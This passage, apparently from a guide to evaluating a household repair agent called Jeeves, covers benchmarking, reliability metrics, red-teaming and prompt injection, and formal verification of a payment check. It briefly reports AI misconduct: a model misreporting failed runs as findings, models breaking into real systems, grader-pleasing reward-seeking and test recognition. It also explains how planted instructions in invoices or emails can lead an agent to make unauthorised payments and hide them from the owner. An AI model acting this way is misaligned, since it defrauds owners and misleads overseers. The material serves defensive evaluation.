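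Each difference in scores needs a margin of error. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), removing the controller from a harness running Gemini 3.6 Flash lowered the score by 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.2 to 18.5. Removing memory and context management lowered it by 2.1 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 7.5 to a gain of 3.1, so the test couldn't show whether they helped. If Jeeves's true success rate were 90% without a layer and 95% with it, and each version were tested on a separate set of tasks, the team would need about 430 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually reduces that number.

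### Results of controlled comparisons

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, carried out much of this procedure on 107 medical tasks. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, with three repeats, for a total of 8,025 runs. They then split the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on repeat σ into parts:

$$\bar y_{mh\sigma}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

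Here μ is the overall average, α the effect of the model and β the effect of the harness. The interaction γ is positive when a model does better in a harness than expected from those two effects, and ε is the variation between repeats. On average across four kinds of task, the model explained 58% of the variance, the harness 12%, the interaction 12% and repeats 18%. No harness was best for all models and tasks. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the leading harness was not clearly ahead of the runner-up.

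On two kinds of task, much of the difference in scores between harnesses came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. The share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points, while scores on the questions that every harness answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Jeeves's team should therefore record unfinished repairs separately from wrong ones.

The researchers also built their own harness and switched off one mechanism at a time. On tasks in a web browser, the results were:

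| Version | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness, average score | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Without summaries of old history | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Without planning | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| With tools hidden behind a search function | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The GPT-OSS figures vary considerably between repeats, but the planning result still shows why testing a second model is necessary. A team might have discarded the planner after testing only Qwen, or called it essential after testing only GPT-OSS.

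The value of summaries also depends on the task. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues added components one at a time to a minimal agent that writes whole programs. Compressing the history cut the score by 4.9 points with one model and 3.9 with another, probably because the agent lost requirements it needed later. But in the medical browser tasks, most runs without summaries exceeded the input limit. Summaries seem to help when the full history would not fit, and to hurt when the agent needs the details more than the space. Jeeves's team should test them on histories as long as a household would produce.

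Hu and colleagues found only small gains from planning. Subagents designed for the task raised scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, but general-purpose subagents lowered them. These results are mildly discouraging for ACE, whose layers have general roles such as strategy and control, though none of the experiments tested ACE.

Better LLMs may also reduce the value of layers. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner-executor pair that used the same model and tools. The pair helped weaker models modestly. With a stronger model, the single agent completed 78.7% of 729 tasks and the pair 78.8%, at a higher cost. Hu and colleagues found a similar trend in fixing software bugs, but the opposite on open-ended programming tasks, where only the stronger models could make good use of a complex harness. A repair with several strangers and an undecided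 owner is fairly open-ended, so neither trend establishes whether a better LLM would make Jeeves's layers less useful. The team has to repeat the comparison when it changes the LLM.

### Measuring reliability

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. In work first released in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures. They tested 15 models on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times, then faced reworded instructions, changed data formats and tool faults injected with a probability of 20%. Each agent also rated its confidence after finishing.

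| Dimension | What the measures cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions and cost | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after faults, format changes and rewording | Most models handled faults and formats well; rewording caused more trouble |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved in recent models; the separation improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA |
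| Safety | How often agents break rules and how much harm results | Recent models broke fewer rules, but serious violations still occurred |

Accuracy rose substantially across 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The measure of outcome consistency is

$$C=\frac{(2s_1-1)^2+(2s_2-1)^2+\dots+(2s_T-1)^2}{T}$$

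where *T* is the number of tasks, *s*₁ is the share of runs in which the agent passes the first task, and so on. A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it passes half the time contributes 0.

Suppose one version of Jeeves passes each task 90% of the time. Its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. A second version always passes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but the second version's owner can learn that Jeeves always fails to arrange boiler repairs, and then arrange them herself. The first version's owner can't predict which attempts will fail, and the chance that five attempts at the same task all succeed is 59%.

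High consistency isn't always preferable, though. If failures are obvious and harmless, the first version can retry and succeed within two attempts 99% of the time, while the second will fail the same tasks every time. An agent that fails everything also has a consistency of 1, so the team has to report accuracy alongside consistency.

Five runs per task also make an agent look more consistent than it is. With *K* runs, the formula overestimates a task's consistency by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* on average, where *p* is the true pass rate. The first Jeeves would therefore score about 0.71 instead of 0.64. Multiplying the gap between each task's score and 1 by *K*/(*K* − 1), or 1.25 here, removes the bias.

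Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark, so their results reflect differences between models more than differences between architectures. But their measures would suit a test of ACE's Agent Model Layer. If the layer gives Jeeves useful self-knowledge, removing it should make Jeeves's confidence predict its success less accurately.

### Benchmark scores and real work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI employees' own work, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable.

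Even the higher of these scores is a failure by Epoch's standard. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the score is the share of an employee's grading criteria that the work meets, and only 100% would make it acceptable without revision. In that earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The earlier round had only 11 tasks, so one task could shift an average noticeably, and research and graphic design are very different from plumbing. Still, the 17-point gap in the later round suggests that models nearly tied on an index can perform very differently at work.

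Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the LLM that writes Jeeves's messages to repairers also grades them, it may approve them because they sound like its own writing. Besides measuring the grader's ordinary errors, people should check a sample of messages without knowing who wrote each one.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Benchmarks contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Agents were more accurate on the clean set and appeared less overconfident, since a wrong answer key can make a justifiably confident agent look mistaken. Faults are common in other benchmarks too. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch recently reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and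 had too little information to judge the other four.

People can remove many errors from a benchmark by solving its tasks independently and inspecting any that every agent fails. This leaves fewer tasks, however, and even a perfect record on 26 independent tasks would only support the claim that an agent's failure rate is below about 11%.

An agent may also have seen the answers in its training data, or find them through a web search during the test. A fixed copy of the relevant web pages, such as Zhu and colleagues use, prevents new searches and gives every agent the same information. But the model still has what it learned in training, and the copy goes out of date as the real web changes. Keeping the tasks private also helps, until they leak. For Jeeves, the team can generate new repairers, prices and faults for each batch, so that memorised answers no longer work, though a model may still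 have been trained on the same general kind of task. If an agent scores much lower on newly written tasks of equal difficulty, that suggests its old score was inflated.

### Agents that recognise tests or please graders

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both were better at spotting tests that involved agents than tests in ordinary chats. An agent doesn't always behave better when it believes it is being tested. The Anthropic models that broke into real systems had discounted evidence that they were no longer in a simulation.

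Jeeves's team can reduce the clues that a task is a test by using real repairers' emails (with permission), realistic delays and messy household records. It can also run matched tasks with and without an obvious clue, such as a repairer called "Test Plumbing Ltd", and compare the rates of rule-breaking. A difference would show that recognising a test affects how often Jeeves breaks rules. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it has no effect, because Jeeves might have recognised both versions as tests without saying so.

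Training can also teach a model to do whatever its grader favors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. A high benchmark score could therefore partly reflect skill at guessing what graders reward, which may not be what an agent's owner wants.

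The best defence is to grade facts that Jeeves can't alter, such as the bank's record and whether the dishwasher works, and to keep some checks out of its instructions. The team can also adapt the experiment by telling Jeeves that the grader rewards fast repairs while the owner wants to approve every price. If Jeeves skips the approval, its good scores elsewhere deserve less trust. Hidden checks make it harder for Jeeves to score well while ignoring what the owner wants, but they don't remove its tendency to try. They also lose their value if developers keep adjusting Jeeves until it passes them, so the team should keep one set of tasks unused until the final evaluation.

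## Testing the agent against attackers

In red teaming, people or programs play an attacker who, unlike a fixed benchmark task, can change a message that fails and try again. For an agent that reads strangers' messages, much of this testing concerns prompt injection. For example, a dishonest repairer could plant instructions for Jeeves in an email, an invoice or a web page without tampering with its software.

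### Planning and running the exercise

Inside the isolated test environment, a red-team exercise on repairs could go as follows:

1. Name what needs protecting. For Jeeves, this includes the owner's money, the approval records and the family's private information.
2. Describe the attackers. A dishonest repairer, a thief using an honest repairer's email account and a teenager in the household have different aims and knowledge.
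3. List what each attacker can reach. The repairer can send invoices and talk to Jeeves by phone, but can't log in to the bank or edit a prompt.
4. Fix the effort: the number of people, their hours, the attempts per scenario, and the model and budget of any automated attacker.
5. Define success before anyone attacks. For the payment rule, it could be a transfer in the mock bank's records without a matching approval.
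6. Attack with both people and programs, and give them the design documents.
7. Confirm each success from the records, then find and repair its cause.
8. Attack the repaired version with fresh attacks as well as the old ones.

Attackers in these tests need the design documents because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once somebody learns how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. An automated search got past it 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% with full information.

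Human and automated attackers are both useful for testing an agent. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while their human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers have improved since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human-written attacks from a public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, but that their own attacker, a group of LLM agents that share notes, still succeeds.

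Jeeves's own report of a run is poor evidence, because an attack can include instructions to hide it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an email assistant marks an urgent message as read and leaves it out of the summary, so its user sees nothing wrong. An agent may also agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out. *GreyZone* (2026), which includes a banking assistant that pays invoices, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the transaction is completed. *CARI* (2026), which attacks coding agents, gives no credit when an agent only describes the harmful operation.

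The trace is still useful because it shows how far a failed attack got. In one *GreyZone* episode, an agent rejected a request but complied when the attacker claimed to be authorised. A team that stopped testing at the first refusal would have recorded a successful defence.

Blocking the exact wording of a successful attack is a weak repair. One model trained to resist known attacks let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% when Nasr and colleagues searched for new ones. Repairing the payment check is better because the check compares amounts and payees, however the email is worded. After any repair, the team should rerun some ordinary tasks to confirm that Jeeves still pays legitimate invoices.

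### Whether a repairer's text reaches the top layer

According to Shapiro and colleagues, the Aspirational Layer receives information only from the other layers, through read-only access that the Global Strategy Layer provides. A repairer therefore can't write to the Aspirational Layer directly, but the repairer's words may still reach it in a summary.

The repairer's email might claim that the owner has already agreed to any extra costs. The Task Prosecution Layer reads the email and reports to the layer above, which summarises the report for the next. By the time it reaches the top, the summary may read "The owner has agreed to extra costs", with no sign that the claim came from the repairer, who wants the money. The Aspirational Layer then receives the claim from a layer it trusts and has no grounds for blocking a $240 payment.

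The team can measure how often the claim reaches the Aspirational Layer by searching the trace for it in any wording. To measure how often the claim changes the layer's decision once there, the team can write it directly into the summary and compare the decisions with those from an otherwise identical summary without it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) uses a similar method on the agent OpenClaw. It tests whether planted text gets into the agent's stored files, then separately tests whether the agent acts on planted text that is already there.

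If the claim reaches the top layer in 40% of runs and changes the decision in 10% of those (illustrative figures), the attack changes the decision in 4% of all runs. The team could reduce the 40% by requiring a source for every statement in the summaries, or the 10% by having the Aspirational Layer request the approval record. Testing only the complete attack would not show which change to try.

The claim may also remain in the Agent Model Layer's memory and cause harm months later. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) has a separate measure for this, which counts an attack chain as successful only if material from one session causes the harm in a later one. It separately records whether the agent finished its user's tasks, because an attack can succeed in the same run. For example, Jeeves could get the dishwasher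 repaired and also pay a fraudster.

### Why privileges don't separate instructions from data

ACE's privileges govern which layer may command or change another. If an attacker tricks the Task Prosecution Layer, for example, that layer still can't rewrite the agent's principles. But the privileges don't control how a higher layer interprets what it reads. An LLM receives its principles, its current task and reports from lower layers as text, and nothing in natural language forces it to treat one sentence as an order and another as information.

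A lower layer can therefore influence a higher one without any right to command it. If the Global Strategy Layer accepts a false claim in a report, it may use its full authority to issue a new order based on that claim. The repairer then gets what he wants even though every layer has respected the privileges. The Global Strategy Layer may also read outside sources itself, so a misleading web page about repair prices could enter the system only one layer below the top.

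*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes this blurring of data and instructions as a general problem in applications built on LLMs. It cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it.

Ordinary software avoids much of this problem by giving data a fixed form. If the harness extracts the payee, amount and date and passes only those to the layers that decide on payment, a number field can't hold an instruction. The repairer can still lie about the amount, but the payment check can catch that. Jeeves can't work entirely this way, because a repairer may need to explain why the job has become more expensive. Labelling that explanation as untrusted may help the LLM, but the LLM can still ignore the label. Proving limits on what Jeeves can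 do even when a lie misleads it is a stronger approach.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some other values:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
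|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from an example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In the study it examines, one method of getting forbidden answers from a model succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. But the first method had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one, so comparing the two figures shows little about which method is better.

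The number of attempts also affects whether Jeeves meets its claimed limit of fewer than one unauthorised payment per 1,000 repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that one repair in 100 involves a dishonest repairer and each of his messages has a 5% chance of working. If he sends one message, Jeeves makes an unauthorised payment in one repair out of 2,000, which is within the limit. If he can send 20, his chance of success rises to 64% and the overall rate rises to about one repair in 156. A simple fix is to have the harness pause the job and alert the owner after two suspicious messages.

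The formula fails when the attempts aren't independent, most often because scenarios differ in difficulty, as benchmark tasks do. If attacks always succeed on one scenario in 100 and never on the rest, the average success rate is still 1%, but repeating attacks on the other 99 achieves nothing. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran 50 attacks on each of 21 scenarios with a small open-weight model. Seven scenarios had success rates above 70%, and three had no successes.

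The results in Dziemian and colleagues' competition also differ from what the formula predicts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5% succeeded. If they had spread those attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had the same chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. Participants chose which scenarios to focus on, which accounts for some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

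Attackers also learn from failure, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. However, an exact check that rejects a mismatched payment will reject the same request every time. The team should therefore report results for each scenario and plot successes against attempts instead of calculating *P*(*k*) from an average.

### Public competitions and the role of government institutes

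The largest measurements of prompt injection come from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), written jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, describes the competition held in March and April 2025. Dziemian and colleagues describe its successor.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
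| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attack must also stay hidden from the user | No | Yes, in most scenarios |

The similar rates per attempt don't show that security stayed the same, because the models, scenarios and definitions of success changed. The 2025 report's higher average of 12.7% is a share of user sessions, not attempts.

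In 2025, instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an unauthorised payment, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. A household that worries mainly about what people say to Jeeves may therefore overlook the more effective kind of attack. The organisers also built a benchmark from the successful attacks. With one attempt per scenario, these attacks made agents break the rules in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they did so in nearly all scenarios for most models.

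Attacks in the 2026 report succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had an easier task than most real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. But they could send only one message, whereas a real repairer can keep writing. Both sets of models are now old, and organisers have repeated the competition several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, also describes a three-week public bug bounty against agents in the harnesses that companies use.

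The UK government institute and its US counterpart coordinated the judging of these competitions in 2025. Initial decisions were automated, and human experts handled appeals. Staff from both institutes co-authored the 2026 report, and both institutes received the full set of attacks. Their involvement makes the judging less dependent on the companies whose models are tested, although those companies also helped sponsor the competitions.

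Jeeves's team can borrow attacks from such a competition, but it should choose them carefully, because a set of attacks that succeeded only against weak models would make Jeeves look safer than it is. In the 2026 competition, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

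### Fixed test sets and what a clean result means

Even good attacks lose their value as tests once developers have seen them. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences marked or repeated text in the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time.

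Kurakin and colleagues repeated this kind of test with current models. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the planted text asks for a random, mostly harmless action, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. This choice prevents a model from passing merely because it recognises that an action is harmful. Their strongest target was Gemini 4 Argon, whose results depended heavily on the attacker:

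| Attacker | Target's reasoning | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which every attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hidden | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Visible | 150 | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden | 320 | 66% |

The first row shows no failures in 100 scenarios, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3% by the formula for clean runs. That bound applies only to similar scenarios and the same attacker with the same effort. A better attacker broke 13 of the 100 scenarios, and 34 when it had more attempts.

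A clean result for Jeeves would similarly mean that these attackers, with this much effort and information, found no way to cause an unauthorised payment. That would be useful evidence that Jeeves can resist attackers of similar or lesser skill, but it would not establish that no attack exists or that Jeeves will resist next year's automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

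The table doesn't predict how often Jeeves would pay a fraudster, though, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the model, and a random harmless action doesn't have to pass a payment check. In a smaller test of an older Gemini model with its outside defences switched on, their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the defences helped, so Jeeves's team has to attack the complete agent.

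### Whether red teaming counts as evidence

Critics argue that red teams differ too much for their results to count as evidence. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. The exercises also differed in length, with some lasting thirty minutes and others two weeks, and in whether they defined harm in detail or left the definition to the tester.

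To see whether this matters, the researchers gave one automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions and produced 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm the attacker looked for typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under test. The experiment tested requests for harmful content, not agents with bank accounts, and the researchers didn't assign the examples at random. Still, a team that tells its testers to look for forged invoices will probably learn little about leaks of private data.

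A grader whose error rates differ between systems can distort the comparison further. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, but a grader with 80% accuracy on both yields success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

These criticisms count strongly against comparing success rates, but much less against a confirmed attack. If the mock bank has recorded a payment without an approval, that payment refutes the claim that no route around the check exists, whether or not the tester had good instructions. Variation between teams matters when they find nothing, or when somebody turns their findings into a percentage.

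A result of "no successful attacks" is easier to interpret when readers know whether the testers spent an afternoon or a month trying. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions or, if that would help real attackers, at least describing their main features. Jeeves's team should also report the testers' experience and hours, the number of attempts per scenario, the automated attacker's model and the grader's error rates.

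Weaknesses planted in a copy of Jeeves can measure how good the attackers are, just as planted violations measure a grader's catch rate. One might be a scheduled payment that skips the check, and another a summary that drops the sender's name. If the attackers find 7 of 10 planted weaknesses, their detection rate is about 70%, although with only 10 planted, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%. If they also find three real weaknesses, dividing by 0.7 suggests that there are about four in total, so one may remain. Again, planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, so this estimate is probably too low. If the attackers miss most of the planted weaknesses, their failure to find real ones is weak evidence that Jeeves is secure.

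Outside testers help because the people who built Jeeves may attack only the parts they already worry about. One skilled tester may be more useful than a hundred casual ones, since four of the five most widely effective attack templates in the 2026 competition each came from a single person.

Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose the developers' team finds eight weaknesses and the outsiders find six, with four found by both. The developers found four of the outsiders' six, or two-thirds, so their eight are perhaps two-thirds of a total of 12. Together the teams have found ten, which leaves about two. The calculation assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the number left is probably higher.

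## Proving key properties

A red team that finds no way to make Jeeves pay without approval may have missed one. Formal verification can rule out every such route, including those nobody thought to try, but the proof applies to a mathematical model of Jeeves rather than to the robot itself. For something as small as a payment routine, the most practical method is model checking, in which a program examines every state the model can reach.

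### Model checking the payment routine

A model checker needs a description of the system as states and transitions. A state gives the value of every variable at one moment, and a transition leads from one state to another. A minimal model of the payment routine has three variables: the price, which is $180 or $240, whether the owner has approved the repair, and whether Jeeves has paid. The price starts at $180, and the other two start at "no". Each transition is one of three events:

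| Event | When it can happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves | Before payment, if there is no approval yet | Approved becomes "yes" |
| The repairer raises the price | Before payment, if the price is $180 | The price becomes $240 |
| Jeeves pays | After approval, if Jeeves has not yet paid | Paid becomes "yes" |

The team then writes the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always, if Jeeves has paid, approval came first" becomes

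$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{paid} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{approved})$$

where **G** means "at every moment", **O** means "now or at some earlier moment", and the arrow means "if … then". Since only one event happens at a time, the approval can't arrive at the same moment as the payment, so it must have come earlier.

The checker starts from the initial state, follows every event that could happen next, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. The three variables have eight combinations of values, and the checker reaches six. It never reaches the two in which Jeeves has paid without an approval, so the property holds for every possible order of events.

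Suppose a programmer now adds a scheduled payment that skips the approval check. The checker finds a state that breaks the property and prints the path to it, which engineers call a counterexample. Here the path has one step, in which the scheduled payment goes out although the price is $180 and nobody has approved it. The team should replay those events on the real code. If the code rejects the payment, the model needs correcting.

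### When the price rises after approval

The model also allows the $60 overpayment, because the repairer can raise the price after the owner has approved. The property still holds because an approval came first, so the checker reports no violation.

The team can't fix this by rewording the property alone. If the price had risen first and the owner had then approved $240, the model would have ended in exactly the same state. The yes/no variable has to become an approved amount: none, $180 or $240. With "none" counting as zero, the new property is

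$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{paid} \rightarrow \mathit{price} \le \mathit{approved\ amount})$$

The owner can now approve a second time after a price rise. The new variables have 12 combinations, and the original routine reaches eight of them. One of the eight breaks the property, and the counterexample shows Jeeves paying more than the owner approved. The team changes the routine so that Jeeves pays only if the approved amount covers the price. The revised routine reaches seven combinations, all of which satisfy the property.

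The repair took a new variable, a new property and a new routine, but it began with somebody realising that an owner who approves $180 has not approved $240. More realisations of this kind will follow. A fuller property would also match the payee and the job:

$$\forall p{:}\mathrm{Pay}\;\;\exists a{:}\mathrm{Approve}.\;\; a \prec p \,\wedge\, a.\mathit{job}=p.\mathit{job} \,\wedge\, a.\mathit{payee}=p.\mathit{payee} \,\wedge\, p.\mathit{amount}\le a.\mathit{amount}$$

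In words, every payment *p* has an earlier approval *a* for the same job, the same payee and at least the same amount. This property still allows Jeeves to pay twice on one approval, or to use an approval that the owner gave in March and has forgotten.

Since a robot that never paid anybody would satisfy all these properties, the team also needs one that requires something to happen, such as "every invoice eventually leads to a payment or a question to the owner":

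$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{invoice} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}(\mathit{paid} \vee \mathit{asked}))$$

Here **F** means "now or later". A counterexample to this property is an endless run, such as one where Jeeves waits forever for the bank to reply and never tells anyone.

Models grow quickly as they become more realistic. If prices and approved amounts can be any whole number of dollars up to 300, and there are ten possible payees, one repair has about 18 million combinations of values. Two simultaneous repairs have more than 300 trillion. The team can avoid most of this growth by recording only whether the approved amount covers the price and whether the payees match, because the property depends on nothing else. Some checkers, such as nuXmv, also use formulas that describe many states at once.

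### Proofs about Soar and ACT-R agents

Rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this" resemble the state transitions used in model checking, so researchers have translated Soar and ACT-R agents into the languages of model checkers. The most detailed example is *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which presents a Soar copilot for an air taxi and a program that translates its rules for the model checker nuXmv. One rule proposes takeoff when the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. The translator turns these conditions into the condition for a transition, and the rule's action into a new value for a variable.

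The team ran 50 queries about two situations, an unreliable position sensor and an aborted landing. They used one type of query to check whether an event always leads to the right response, for example whether the agent eventually marks the GPS as unreliable after its error exceeds the limit. Verification and simulation together exposed nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. One rule covered throttle values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, which let the throttle go past its maximum. In another case, the agent recommended switching to a different sensor without checking that the other sensor was reliable.

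A clean result can come from a translation error. One wrongly declared variable made the checker pass every property that should have failed. Jeeves's team can guard against this by running the checker on a false property, such as "Jeeves never pays". If the model is sound, the checker should find a counterexample, in this case an ordinary approved payment.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also proved properties of the pilot and copilot together, but only by assuming that the pilot answers every warning about a sensor. They left late or missing answers, and agents that learn, for future work. A proof about Jeeves and its owner would need a similar assumption, and owners may be less attentive than pilots.

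ACT-R predicts how long each mental step takes. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) translates ACT-R models into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, then runs an automatic search of these for defects and tests how well the method scales. *But does it really do that?* describes the defects involved, which repeated runs of a model rarely reveal: situations in which no rule applies, rules that store false knowledge, and badly chosen settings. Other work, such as *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R*, tries to ensure that the translation is right by giving ACT-R a precise mathematical meaning against which to check the timed automata. *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* translates Soar agents for Uppaal, a checker for timed automata.

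Ganeriwala and colleagues' attempt to cover both architectures through the Common Model is at an earlier stage. Besides the hungry and thirsty agent, they modelled a memory task and a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. They found translating the models into nuXmv's language by hand tedious and error-prone, and they did not run the checker on the results. The translation also leaves out ACT-R's random memory retrieval and Soar's learning. These omissions matter most for the memory task, where ACT-R's version relies on activation levels, which the translation drops, to reproduce the way people take longer to recall a fact when its parts have many associations.

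### Proofs about an agent that contains an LLM

An LLM has no rules to translate into a formal model, and it can answer an invoice with any text. Engineers therefore prove properties of the system around it. One method is to model the LLM as a component that may produce any output at any time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports this method in its survey of 38 studies.

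In the payment model, this means the LLM may request any payment, to anyone, at any time. If the property still holds, the harness is safe against misreadings, inventions and prompt injection alike, because the proof makes no assumption about why the LLM made the request. But if the LLM also records the owner's approvals, the checker finds a run in which the LLM records an approval that the owner never gave. The team can then either keep the proof by having owners approve amounts with a button that the LLM can't press, or let Jeeves interpret replies like "fine, go ahead", which is more convenient, and measure how often it gets them wrong.

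Checks of this kind can find real gaps in approval steps. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that examines the graph of steps that developers lay out for an agent. Of 18 such workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second, even for graphs with 5,000 nodes. But it works only if developers fix the graph in advance, and many agents decide their steps as they go.

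### Soteria's checked plans

A more flexible approach is to have the LLM write a plan in a language that a computer can check. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. An LLM reads the organisation's policy and tool descriptions and drafts formal rules. People then go through the policy clause by clause and correct or add rules.
2. For each task, the LLM writes a plan as a set of states and transitions, reusing checked plans for standard procedures such as refunds.
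3. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.
4. If a check fails, the LLM receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times. If the plan still fails, Soteria uses the best partly verified version.
5. During the task, a monitor compares each proposed tool call with the rules and blocks violations. The plan then shows the agent what else it could do.

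For example, an airline's policy may require an agent to check that no flight has already departed before it cancels a booking. If a plan looks up the booking, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it without this check, Dafny rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. Another rule requires a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same booking. Jeeves's payment property has much the same form, with the approval in place of the lookup.

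The researchers tested Soteria with four LLMs on 207 tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, were:

| Benchmark | Success, best rival | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no safeguards | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
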